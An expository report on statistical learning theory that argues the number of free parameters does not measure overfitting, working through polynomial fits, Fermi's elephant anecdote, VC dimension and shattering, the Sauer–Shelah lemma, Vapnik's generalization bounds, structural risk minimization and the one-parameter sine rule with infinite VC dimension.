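# Why the number of free parameters does not measure overfitting: VC dimension and model complexity

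## Overfitting and the habit of counting parameters

A model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data and therefore predicts new data less well. A common rule is that the more adjustable numbers, or parameters, a model has, the more likely it is to overfit. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* gives the rule in its usual form, attributing overfitting to model complexity and describing the complex model as the one "with more parameters". Vladimir Vapnik, who founded the branch of statistics now called VC theory with Alexey Chervonenkis, held that parameters were the wrong thing to count. He replaced them with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a model can label in every possible way with two labels.

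The rule has real support, though, and in the best-known teaching example it is exactly right.

### Terms and one assumption

In this report, a model is a formula with some numbers left open. These numbers are its free parameters, and fitting the model to data sets their values. The straight line y = a + bx has two free parameters, a and b. Each choice of a and b gives one function, and the model class is the set of all functions the formula can express as its parameters vary. People use "the model" for both the class and the single fitted function, which causes confusion because VC dimension is a property of the class only.

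The training data consist of n examples, each an input x paired with an outcome y. To score a function f on an example one needs a measure of error. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the squared difference between f(x) and y; for sorting things into two categories it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then:

- training error = (1/n) × the sum of the errors of the fitted f on the n training examples;
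- true risk = the expected error of f on a new example from the same source;
- generalization gap = true risk − training error.

Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because the source is unknown. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside before fitting and estimate the risk from the average error on those examples, called the test error. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, call the training error in-sample error and the test error out-of-sample error.

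The phrase "the same source" assumes that there is one fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y), and that every example, old or new, is drawn from it independently of the others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) explains that the theory assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution. But the distribution must not change, so the theory may well not apply to a model fitted to last year's prices and used on next year's.

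Under this assumption, the law of large numbers implies that the training error of any function chosen in advance approaches its true risk as the sample grows. A fitting procedure, however, picks a function from the class because its error on these particular examples is low, and some of that low error may be due to chance. Training error therefore tends to underestimate true risk, and a richer class may make this worse because it contains more functions that could fit the sample by chance. A gap between training error and true risk is not enough to count as overfitting in the sense used here, because a function with zero training error and a noticeable gap can still predict better than every available alternative.

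### Ten points and three curves

Suppose the true relationship is the line y = 2x, which Mehta and colleagues also use, and we observe it at the inputs x = 1, 2, …, 10. A coin toss decides whether each outcome is 1 above or 1 below the line. One run of tosses gives the outcomes 1, 5, 7, 7, 11, 11, 13, 15, 19, 21. We fit polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 9, which have two, four and ten coefficients, by least squares. This method chooses the coefficients that minimize the training error.

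| | True line | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared training error | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Value at x = 1.5 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.96 | −5.99 |
| Value at x = 5.5 | 11 | 11.00 | 10.69 | 11.26 |
| Value at x = 9.5 | 19 | 19.15 | 19.63 | 27.71 |
| Value at x = 11 | 22 | 22.20 | 26.00 | −539 |

The degree-9 curve passes through every point. In the middle of the range it stays close to the true line, near the ends it misses by almost 9, and one step beyond the last point it is off by 561. (That last row is a test of extrapolation. If new inputs only ever fall between 1 and 10, it does not enter the true risk, and the rows above it are the fair comparison.)

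These tosses are not unusual. With equally spaced inputs, the value of the degree-9 curve at x = 11 is a weighted sum of the ten outcomes, with weights −1, 10, −45, 120, −210, 252, −210, 120, −45 and 10. On noise-free data, this sum is exactly 22. With noise, an error of 1 in a single outcome can change it by as much as 252. Over many repetitions, the typical (root-mean-square) miss at x = 11 is about 430 for degree 9, compared with 1.9 for the cubic and 0.7 for the straight line.

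Counting coefficients works so well here because each new coefficient lets the curve fit one more arbitrary outcome. We can see this by building the polynomial one term at a time. The first term is a constant equal to the first outcome. The second is a multiple of (x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 and so doesn't change the curve's value there. We choose the multiple so that the curve meets the second outcome. The third term is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero at both of the first two points, and we choose it to meet the third outcome. Continuing this way, ten coefficients can fit any ten outcomes.

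Polynomials of degree 9 or less can fit at most ten arbitrary outcomes. Two different polynomials in this class cannot agree at ten inputs, because their difference would have ten roots, and a nonzero polynomial of degree 9 or less has at most nine. Ten points therefore determine the curve, including its value at an eleventh input. For polynomials, then, the number of free parameters equals the number of arbitrary outcomes that the class can fit, even if those outcomes are random coin tosses.

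The degree-9 class includes the true line, since one can set the higher coefficients to zero. Least squares doesn't select that line because it minimizes only training error, and the true line has the highest training error in the table. A larger class contains better functions, but also more functions whose training error understates their error on new data.

The example of overfitting that most students meet uses a sine curve. *Underfitting and Overfitting*, a set of lecture slides by Bekkers, reproduces it from Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook. Polynomials of degree 0 to 9 are fitted to ten noisy points. Degrees 3 to 8 predict new points reasonably well, but degree 9 has zero training error and a very large test error. The largest coefficient in the cubic is about 25 in absolute value, while two in the degree-9 fit exceed a million and have opposite signs, so enormous terms cancel at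 the data points but not elsewhere. Lukoševičius (2017) ran a similar exercise with ten training inputs placed at random. Degree 4 did best on ten held-out points, while degree 9 had a root-mean-square error there of about 1,351, even though the sine curve stays between −1 and 1. Random placement makes the problem worse than even spacing does, because two inputs can be very close together, and a curve through both points must then climb very steeply.

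A high degree or a large number of coefficients does not by itself make a fit predict badly. Mehta and colleagues found that with ten noise-free points from the line, the cubic and tenth-degree fits did about as well as the straight-line fit. With 100 noisy points, the tenth-degree fit predicted worst, even when a tenth-degree polynomial had generated the data. With 10,000 noisy points from that same polynomial, it predicted best over the training range. In this example, how well a fit predicts depends on the number of coefficients relative to the number of examples and the amount of noise.

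People still dispute how much the example proves. *Free Poly* (2025), a blog post, recounts an argument started by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, who holds that people often apply the label "overfitting" afterwards to a model that was simply wrong, for instance because it lacked an important feature. Several critics replied with the textbook polynomials. The post itself argues that high-degree polynomials can be very useful in machine learning. The arithmetic above is correct, but it cannot establish a general law about parameters because it covers only one kind of class, fitted by least squares with nothing to restrain the coefficients.

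### Where the habit comes from

Much of the habit goes back to the way R. A. Fisher set up applied statistics in the first half of the twentieth century. Learning an unknown probability law from data is very hard in general. Vapnik's lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, describe what he calls Fisher's simplification. The statistician assumes that the unknown function belongs to a family with a known formula and n free parameters, and that the noise follows a known law, such as the normal distribution. Only the n parameters then need to be estimated, and maximum likelihood does this by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. With normal noise, this amounts to least squares.

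In that setting, the parameter count is the natural measure of difficulty, because the unknown is a list of n numbers and the data have to determine each one. AIC and BIC, two widely used criteria for choosing between models, likewise penalize a model for every parameter. Vapnik also explains in his slides why this approach ran into trouble. If approximating a function of one input takes N terms, approximating an equally smooth function of d inputs takes N to the power d. With ten terms for one input, a function of six inputs takes a million coefficients, and estimating them well takes some multiple of a million observations.

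One rule of thumb is to have about ten times as many examples as parameters. In *Universal Learning Technology*, a 2005 article for the journal of the electronics company NEC, Vapnik writes that classical statistics could not justify its methods when the ratio of examples to parameters was small, "say less than 10". He is describing the limits of a tradition he wanted to leave, not recommending a ratio. Bishop's textbook, in the pages that Bekkers reproduces, mentions a multiple of "say 5 or 10" as a rough heuristic that some people advocate. Bishop doubts the heuristic because the number of parameters is not necessarily the best measure of complexity, and because it seems more reasonable to match a model's complexity to the problem than to the amount of data available.

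Physicists have their own source for the habit of counting parameters, a story told in Dyson (2004). In the spring of 1953, Dyson took his group's calculations of how mesons scatter off protons to Enrico Fermi in Chicago. The calculated numbers agreed well with Fermi's measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters had gone into them, and Dyson said four. Fermi replied that John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that a fifth would let him wiggle the trunk. In a spoken version recorded by Web of Stories, Fermi asks about "free parameters", the term used here.

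The story is weaker evidence for parameter counting than its fame suggests. It is Dyson's memory, after fifty years, of Fermi quoting someone else. Before mentioning the elephant, Fermi had made a more basic objection: the theory had neither a clear physical picture nor self-consistent mathematics behind it, and its four parameters came from cut-offs with no basis in either. Dyson concluded that Fermi had been right, because no theory of the strong forces could have been adequate before quarks were discovered. Adjustable parameters had made a wrong theory fit the data, which does not establish that four is a large number of parameters.

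People have since tried to draw the elephant, and Jin and Yuan (2024) review the attempts in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*. In 1975, Wei needed more than 20 parameters for a reasonable likeness. In 2010, Mayer and colleagues used four complex numbers, which amount to eight real parameters, or twenty if one includes the coefficients they set to zero. Jin and Yuan's own curve, an elephant's face seen from the front, has four nonzero coefficients, but it also uses an average radius taken from the drawing, and they concede that one could count eight parameters. So even for a single explicit curve, the total depends on what one counts as a parameter.

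### Vapnik's thesis

A parameter count depends on how the formula is written, while overfitting depends on which functions the formula can produce and how the fitting procedure chooses among them. For example, the line y = bx can be rewritten as y = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)x, which has three parameters instead of one but defines the same model class and gives the same least-squares fits.

Vapnik argues that a model can overfit with few parameters and avoid overfitting with many. In the NEC article, he says that VC dimension can be equal to, much larger than, or much smaller than the number of free parameters. His standard example of equality is the linear classifier, which separates two categories with a flat boundary. With n input variables, it has n + 1 parameters and a VC dimension of n + 1.

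Vapnik gives an example of a rule that has only one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension. It labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). On suitably chosen points, some value of a reproduces any given set of labels, even a random one. He also considers flat boundaries that keep a wide margin, meaning a large distance to the nearest training points. The VC dimension of this class can stay small however many parameters the boundary has. Vapnik built a practical method on this, the support vector machine, and he remarks that it goes against the advice of Occam's razor by deliberately increasing the number of parameters.

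Parameter counts can mislead in both directions, but people still use them partly because VC dimension rises with the count in many common models. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that VC dimension is often roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and that it grows with that number in various kinds of neural network. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also says that it tends to grow with the count in many model families of interest. Someone who works only with such families will rarely see the rule of thumb fail. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* is more cautious, saying only that a model with more parameters "might be considered more complex", and that the same may hold for one whose parameters can take a wider range of values. *Predictability, complexity and learning*, a paper on information theory and learning, says that counting parameters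 is "not quite enough" to characterize a model class.

Vapnik sometimes fails to distinguish two claims about VC dimension. The first, a theorem, is that a model class's training error is guaranteed to be close to true risk, given enough examples and whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg stresses that such guarantees are worst-case statements, since they must hold even for distributions that nobody expects to meet. The second claim is that VC dimension determines whether a particular trained model will overfit on the data it actually faces. The theorem does not imply this, yet Vapnik asserts in his slides that without a finite VC dimension "the generalization is impossible". He is more careful in his NEC article, where he writes that VC dimension describes generalization for all possible environments, while a different quantity, the VC entropy,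 describes it for a given one. An infinite VC dimension means that no sample size is large enough for every distribution at once, but a model may still generalize on a particular distribution.

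## What VC dimension measures and what it guarantees

On pages 78 to 85 of *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (second edition, 2000), Vapnik defines VC dimension, uses it to bound the generalization gap, and argues that a general guarantee requires a finite VC dimension.

Here, labels are + or −, the error on an example is 0 or 1, l is the number of training examples (Vapnik's notation), and n is the number of input variables.

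### Shattering

A set of k points can be labelled + or − in 2^k ways. A model class shatters the set if, for every one of these labellings, it contains a function that produces it. The VC dimension, h, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

A straight line in the plane can classify points by labelling one side + and the other −. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings. In two of these, all three labels agree, and a line that misses the triangle produces them. In the other six, one label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from the others. Lines therefore shatter these three points.

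Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or between two others, no line can label it + and the rest −, because any half-plane that contains the rest also contains it. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No line can label one pair of opposite corners + and the other pair −, because the crossing point lies between the two + corners and also between the two − corners, so it would have to be on both sides of the line. Hence h = 3.

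The definition requires only one shattered set of size h, and other sets of that size may fail. The class cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two, but h is still 3 because the class can shatter the triangle. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) make the same point in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Proving that the VC dimension is at most h takes more work, since one has to show that no set of h + 1 points can be shattered. The points are chosen first, and the class must then be able to produce every labelling of those same points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that separating the points correctly for one labelling is not shattering.

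The proof that linear classifiers with n inputs have h = n + 1 shows why h equals their number of parameters. The classifier computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and outputs +1 if f(x) is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The class shatters the n + 1 points made up of the origin and the n points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. For any labeling of these points, b can be half the label wanted at the origin, and each wᵢ can be the label wanted at the point whose i-th coordinate is 1. Then f equals half the wanted label at the origin and the wanted label plus or minus ½ at each other point, so it has the right sign at all of them.

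For any n + 2 points p₁, p₂, …, there are numbers c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, that add up to zero and satisfy c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … = 0, because these conditions give only n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. Then c₁f(p₁) + c₂f(p₂) + … = 0 for every linear f. No linear classifier can label the points + wherever c is positive and − wherever c is negative, because its f would make at least one term of this sum positive and none negative, so the sum could not be zero.

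Each of the n + 1 equations corresponds to one parameter, either one of the w's or b. h equals the number of parameters because f is a weighted sum of its parameters, which can take any value. The same reasoning applies to the polynomials in the ten-point example. The sign of a degree-9 polynomial is a linear classifier with nine inputs, x, x², …, x⁹, so h is at most 10. It is exactly 10 because ten coefficients can fit any ten outcomes.

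Shattering requires two labels, but regression functions have numerical values. Vapnik therefore turns each function f into a family of yes-or-no rules, "is f(x) at least β?", with one rule for every level β. The VC dimension of the original class is the VC dimension of the full set of these rules. For linear functions it is again n + 1, because changing β has the same effect as changing the constant b.

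### How the number of labellings grows

The plane contains infinitely many lines, but they produce at most 2^l labellings of l given points. The growth function N(l) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any l points. (Vapnik uses the term "growth function" for the natural logarithm of this number.) The VC dimension is the largest l for which N(l) = 2^l.

The table compares the number of possible labellings of l points with the number that lines can produce when no three points lie on a line, which is l² − l + 2. The last column gives an upper bound that holds for every class with h = 3.

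| Points | All labellings | Labellings by lines | Ceiling for h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9,902 | 166,751 |

The ceiling is the number of ways to pick at most h of the l points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found this result, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published it independently in 1972. It is now usually called the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

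The lemma follows from the slightly stronger statement that any collection of N different labellings shatters at least N subsets of the points, counting the empty subset. One labelling shatters the empty subset, so the statement holds for N = 1. In a larger collection, some labellings disagree on at least one point. Any such point splits the collection into two smaller groups, the labellings that mark it + and those that mark it −. If the statement holds for smaller collections, the numbers of subsets shattered by the two groups add up to at least N. None of these subsets contains the chosen point, since its label is constant within each group. The sum counts a subset twice if both groups shatter it, but then the full collection also shatters that subset with the chosen point added, which makes up for the double count. So the full collection shatters at least N subsets. If the class has VC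 dimension h, none of these subsets has more than h points, so N cannot exceed the number of subsets with at most h points.

For l of at least h, the ceiling is at most (el/h)^h, a polynomial in l, where e is about 2.718. A class therefore either produces all 2^l labellings for every l, in which case h is infinite, or is limited to polynomial growth once l exceeds h. This rules out any intermediate rate. In Vapnik's example, the logarithm of N(l) cannot grow like the square root of l. A class with finite h can still contain infinitely many functions, but in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* it cannot "keep encoding independent bits" as the sample grows.

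### From one function to the whole class

If a single function is chosen before anyone sees the data, its training error is an average of l independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the true risk by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2lε²). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

The inequality does not apply to a function chosen by looking at the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is − below 0.5 and + at or above it. A classifier repeats the training label at every training input and answers + everywhere else. Its training error is 0, but its true risk is ½, no better than guessing, however large the sample.

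Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this by bounding the gap for every function in the class at once. If no function in the class has a gap above ε, then the function that any fitting procedure selects from it has a gap of at most ε. Uniform convergence means the largest gap in the class shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

For a class of m functions, adding up the m separate probabilities of failure gives at most 2m exp(−2lε²). This bound can be small even when m is very large. With 10,000 examples, a class of 10²⁰ functions has less than a 4% chance of containing a function with a gap of 0.05 or more.

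For an infinite class the sum is useless, so the proof brings in a second, imaginary sample of l examples, known as the ghost sample. Nobody needs to collect it. If a function's training error is far from its true risk, it will probably also be far from the function's error on the ghost sample. It is therefore enough to compare errors on the two samples, and this comparison involves only 2l points, on which the class produces at most N(2l) labellings. Given the 2l examples, chance alone decides which half is the training sample. For any one labelling, it is very unlikely that most of the mistakes fall in the same half. Adding up over all the labellings gives, with the constants in Vapnik's book:

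probability that some function has a gap above ε ≤ 4 N(2l) exp(−lε²).

If h is finite, N(2l) grows only polynomially, so the exponential factor drives the right-hand side to zero as l increases. If h is infinite, N(2l) = 2^(2l), which grows faster than exp(−lε²) shrinks for any possible gap ε, so the inequality gives no guarantee.

### The bound, with numbers

To turn this into a bound on true risk, replace N(2l) by its ceiling (2el/h)^h, set the right-hand side equal to a small probability η, and solve for ε. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − η, every function in the class satisfies

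true risk ≤ training error + ½√E, where E = 4[h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l.

A linear classifier with 10 inputs has h = 11. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, ln(2l/h) is about 7.51, the square bracket is 11 × 8.51 + 4.38 ≈ 97.9, and E is 0.039, so the gap is at most 0.10 with 95% probability. With 1,000 inputs, h = 1,001 and E = 1.60, so the bound allows a gap of 0.63. This bound is vacuous even if the training error is zero, because tossing a coin gives a true risk of 0.5. Vapnik notes that the bounds are informative only when E is below 1, which for 10,000 examples means an h of at most 541. Reducing the allowed gap to 0.10 with h = 1,001 would require about 844,000 examples.

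A model can generalize well even when its bound is vacuous. A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs may predict very well after 10,000 examples, although the bound doesn't guarantee that it will. Modern neural networks also often generalize well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical bounds are vacuous for these networks because their model classes are so large.

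The formula does not include the number of parameters, which matters in this example only because it equals h for linear classifiers. For the one-parameter sine rule, h is infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee. For wide-margin boundaries, h can be far below the number of parameters. Sterkenburg adds that the capacity of a class does not depend on how one describes its functions.

The formula also leaves out the data distribution and the fitting procedure. The bound covers every function in the class under every distribution, so it must hold for the worst combination of function and distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf see this as a strength because the bound holds even for procedures that do not fully minimize training error, and as a weakness because a bound that used more information about the chosen function might be tighter.

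Comparison with a test set shows how much this generality loosens the bound. Suppose someone has 10,000 further examples that nobody looks at until training is over. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the trained classifier h as it would to any single fixed function. With 95% probability, the test error is within 0.014 of the true risk, whatever h is.

Some of the looseness came from the proofs, and better proofs have reduced it. Vapnik recounts that the exponent in the 1968 result was −lε²/8. With that exponent, the gap for h = 11 would be 0.28 instead of 0.10. He reduced the divisor to 4 in 1979, and in 1991 Léon Bottou showed him a proof that needed no divisor. Vapnik also gives a version of the bound that is tighter when training error is low. If a function makes no training errors, its true risk is at most E, which is 0.04 in the h = 11 example. For h = 1,001, this version is also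 vacuous.

The upper bound cannot be improved much in the worst case. It is of order √((h/l) ln(l/h)), and Vapnik cites lower bounds of order √(h/l). Sterkenburg gives the corresponding sample size. Up to constant factors, a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires (h + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Doubling h roughly doubles the number of examples needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

### Structural risk minimization

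Enlarging a class tends to lower the training error but raises the allowed gap. Minimizing training error within one fixed class does not account for the second effect, because the VC dimension h is constant there. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore proposed structural risk minimization, in which h is also chosen. One takes a sequence of nested classes with increasing VC dimension, finds the function with the lowest training error in each, adds the allowed gap to that error, and keeps the function with the lowest sum.

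For example, suppose we train linear classifiers on 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each, using the first 2, 10, 100 or all 1,000 inputs. The training errors below are invented, but the gaps come from the formula with η = 0.05.

| Inputs used | h | Training error | Allowed gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
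| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Choosing by training error alone would lead to the largest class, while structural risk minimization leads to the classifier with ten inputs. One has to fix the sequence of classes before looking at the data, since the bound holds only if the class does not depend on the sample. For the bounds to hold in all the classes at once, one also has to divide η by the number of classes, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. Here this raises the allowed gap for h = 11 only from 0.0990 to 0.0997.

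Like AIC and BIC, the method adds a penalty to a measure of fit, but its penalty depends on h rather than on the number of parameters. This difference doesn't change the ranking in the table, because every class there is linear.

Vapnik designed the method for small samples, which, as a rule of thumb, he takes to mean a ratio l/h below about 20. With 10,000 examples, a ratio of 20 means h = 500, and the bound still allows a gap of 0.48. For samples that are small in this sense, the sum is therefore often too high to constrain the true risk. It may still rank the classes sensibly, but the theorem does not guarantee that the class with the lowest bound has the lowest risk.

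The sequence of classes can also be infinite. The polynomials of each degree form a class with finite h, but together they can fit any labels on any number of distinct points, so the combined class has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik nevertheless reports in his NEC article that structural risk minimization is "strongly universally consistent" when the combined class is large enough. This means that, as examples accumulate, the true risk converges with probability one to the lowest achievable value, whatever the distribution.

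### When a finite VC dimension is necessary

This result is hard to square with the word "impossible" in Vapnik's 2004 slides. The theorem behind it is narrower. For a class of two-valued functions, and leaving aside a technical condition on measurability, these two statements are equivalent:

- The VC dimension of the class is finite.
- For every ε and δ above zero there is a sample size m such that, under every distribution, m or more examples give a probability of at least 1 − δ that no function in the class has a gap above ε.

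Sterkenburg lists two further equivalent statements. One is that some learning method comes within ε of the best function in the class, again with a sample size that works for every distribution. The other is that minimizing training error is such a method.

The sample size m is chosen before the distribution, and the proof of necessity relies on this order. Suppose h is infinite, and fix a value of m. The class shatters some set of 2m points. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed over these points, and let the true label always be +. A sample of m examples misses at least half of the points. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on all the others. This function has a training error of 0 and a true risk of at least ½, so m is too small. The same argument works for every other value of m, with a different distribution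 each time.

This argument only shows that the class contains a bad function, which a sensible fitting procedure might never select. A variant of the argument covers every procedure. Suppose coin tosses determine the true labels of the 2m points. On points outside the sample, any procedure is wrong half the time on average, so its average true risk is at least ¼, even though the class contains a function that makes no errors.

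In both versions, the troublesome distribution depends on m. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object that this describes practice poorly, because in practice the source of the data stays fixed while the sample grows. They let the speed of learning depend on the distribution, and they assume that the class contains functions whose true risk is zero or arbitrarily close to it. Under mild technical conditions, every class, even one with infinite VC dimension, then has a learning method whose expected error goes to zero under every such distribution. So Vapnik's claim that generalization is "impossible" is false if "generalization" has its ordinary meaning.

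The book is more precise than the slides, because it links finite VC dimension to consistency "independent of the probability measure". But on page 80, Vapnik writes that if uniform convergence holds for any distribution, then the VC dimension is finite. An example from Bousquet and colleagues shows that this is wrong if the distributions are taken one at a time. Let the inputs be the natural numbers, and let the class contain every possible labelling of them, so that its VC dimension is infinite. Any single distribution puts almost all of its probability on finitely many numbers, and a large enough sample shows accurately how often each of these occurs, and with which label. The remaining numbers contribute too little to matter. The largest gap in the class therefore goes to zero under every distribution, and any procedure that minimizes training error eventually succeeds. However, learning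 can be arbitrarily slow, with no rate that holds for all distributions, because a distribution can spread its probability over as many numbers as one likes.

Vapnik's VC entropy, which is defined for a single distribution, explains this example. It is the average, over samples of size l from that distribution, of the logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on the sample. If the VC entropy divided by l goes to zero as l grows, uniform convergence holds for that distribution. On the natural numbers, a sample with d distinct values has 2^d labellings. Under any fixed distribution, repeated values become so common that d/l goes to zero, and the entropy condition holds. The growth function is the largest number of labellings on any sample of size l, rather than an average. It stays at 2^l because one can always choose l different numbers.

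Learning can even be fast for a different class of infinite VC dimension. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points. Each function in the class labels some points of a single block + and everything else −. The class shatters every block, so h is infinite. A learner can answer − everywhere until it sees a + example, which identifies the block and leaves only finitely many functions. Under each distribution that fits the class, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the distribution, so nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution.

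These examples assume that a nearly perfect function exists. Nearest-neighbour classification shows that learning is not impossible with noisy labels either, even for a rule that can fit any labels. The one-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input, so it can reproduce any labels on any distinct points. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider a case in which every input has a 90% chance of the label +. The best rule always answers + and has a true risk of 0.10. The one-neighbour rule has a training error of 0 and a true risk of about 0.18, however many examples it has. Fitting the noise raises its risk, but it still predicts far better than guessing. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if the rule instead takes a majority vote among k neighbours, and k grows without limit but more slowly than the sample size, the true risk approaches the best possible value under every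 distribution.

When the VC dimension is infinite, a procedure's success can depend on which function it selects from the many with minimal training error. In a variant of the block example, Bousquet and colleagues allow only functions that mark at least half of a block +. A suitable procedure's error still falls exponentially fast. But when every label in the sample is −, another procedure that also minimizes training error can choose a function whose + labels all lie on points outside the sample. For some distributions, its error then falls arbitrarily slowly.

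## How a single parameter can have unlimited capacity

The classes of infinite VC dimension described so far were defined to allow a great many labellings. Vapnik's sine rule also has infinite VC dimension, but its formula is short and has only one adjustable number, a. It labels a number z as 1 if sin(az) is positive and as 0 otherwise. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) credits the example to E. Levin and J. S. Denker.

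### The construction

To prove that the VC dimension is infinite, one has to find, for every l, a set of l points that the rule shatters. The points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, down to 10^(−l), will do. Call them z₁ to z_l, and let d₁ to d_l be the labels we want, each of them 0 or 1. Then set

a = π × (1 + (1 − d₁) × 10 + (1 − d₂) × 100 + … + (1 − d_l) × 10^l).

The expression in brackets is a whole number whose last digit is always 1. The digits to the left of that 1 are the labels d₁, d₂, and so on, read from right to left, with 0 and 1 swapped.

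Multiplying a by z_j moves the decimal point of this number j places to the left, so the digit for d_j becomes the units digit. The digits to its left form a multiple of 10, which doesn't affect the sine because 10π is five full turns of the circle. The units digit adds nothing to the angle if d_j = 1, and adds π, a half turn, if d_j = 0. The digits after the decimal point are all 0s and 1s and end in a 1, so their total value is more than 0 and less than 1/9. If d_j = 1, the angle therefore lies between 0 and π/9, where the sine is positive. If d_j = 0, it lies between π and 10π/9, where the sine is negative. Each point gets the label we wanted, for any choice of labels and any l.

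For the labels 1, 0, 1, the bracket is 1 + 100 = 101, so a = 101π:

| z | az | Without full turns | Sine | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1π | 0.1π | 0.309 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.01π | 1.01π | −0.031 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.101π | 0.101π | 0.312 | 1 |

Without the final digit 1, the part after the decimal point could be zero. The sine would then be zero too, and a point that should be labelled 1 would get the label 0.

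Powers of ten make the digits easy to read, but powers of two also work. If the points are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and 2, 4, 8 replace 10, 100, 1,000 in the formula, the fractional part of each angle divided by π is still more than 0 and less than 1. The labels 1, 0, 1 now give a = 5π, and the angles are 2.5π, 1.25π and 0.625π, whose sines have the right signs. In binary, a/π has one bit per label, plus the final 1.

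### Which points the rule can shatter

The sine rule cannot shatter a set that contains the point z = 0, because sin(0) = 0 whatever a is, so that point always gets the label 0. People often state the result too strongly. For example, *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009), which criticizes the philosopher Karl Popper for calling sine curves simple, incorrectly states that the rule shatters "any finite set of distinct points" on the line.

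Burges gives a less trivial counterexample, the four equally spaced points z, 2z, 3z and 4z, which the rule cannot label 1, 1, 0, 1. Let φ be the angle az after removing full turns. The label 1 at z requires φ to be between 0 and π. The label 1 at 2z then requires 2φ to be less than π, so φ is less than π/2. The label 0 at 3z requires 3φ to be at least π, so φ is at least π/3. But then 4φ lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so 4z gets the label 0. The only other labelling of these points that the rule cannot produce is 0, 1, 1, 1.

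The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) contain the same overstatement about a slightly richer rule, the sign of sin(ωx + θ), which can also shift the wave sideways. Five equally spaced points are a counterexample, because no choice of ω and θ gives them the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The proof uses an identity from *Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023). For any three neighbouring points, the outer two values of the sine add up to the middle value times a constant that depends only on ω and the spacing. These labels require the first three values to be positive, so the constant must be positive. But in the last three, the outer values must be positive and the middle one must not be, so the constant would have to be negative.

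None of this affects the VC dimension, because the rule has to shatter only *some* set of each size. Lines in the plane, for example, have VC dimension 3 even though they cannot shatter three points in a row. *From Approximation to Emergence* correctly limits the statement to "carefully chosen points".

The points don't need to be chosen very carefully, though. Yarotsky proves that curves of the form c·sin(ωx) can come as close as one likes to any values at all on a set of points that are rationally independent. This means that no combination of the points with whole-number multipliers adds up to zero, except the one in which every multiplier is zero. By a classical theorem of Kronecker, the angles ωx₁, ωx₂, … at such points come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of angles as ω varies. If one draws points at random from a continuous distribution, they are rationally independent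 with probability one. So the claim in Corfield and colleagues, though false as stated, is true of almost every set of real numbers. It fails for evenly spaced inputs, which are common in practice, for instance in daily measurements. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary for labels. The points 0.1 and 0.01 are not rationally independent, since the first is ten times the second.)

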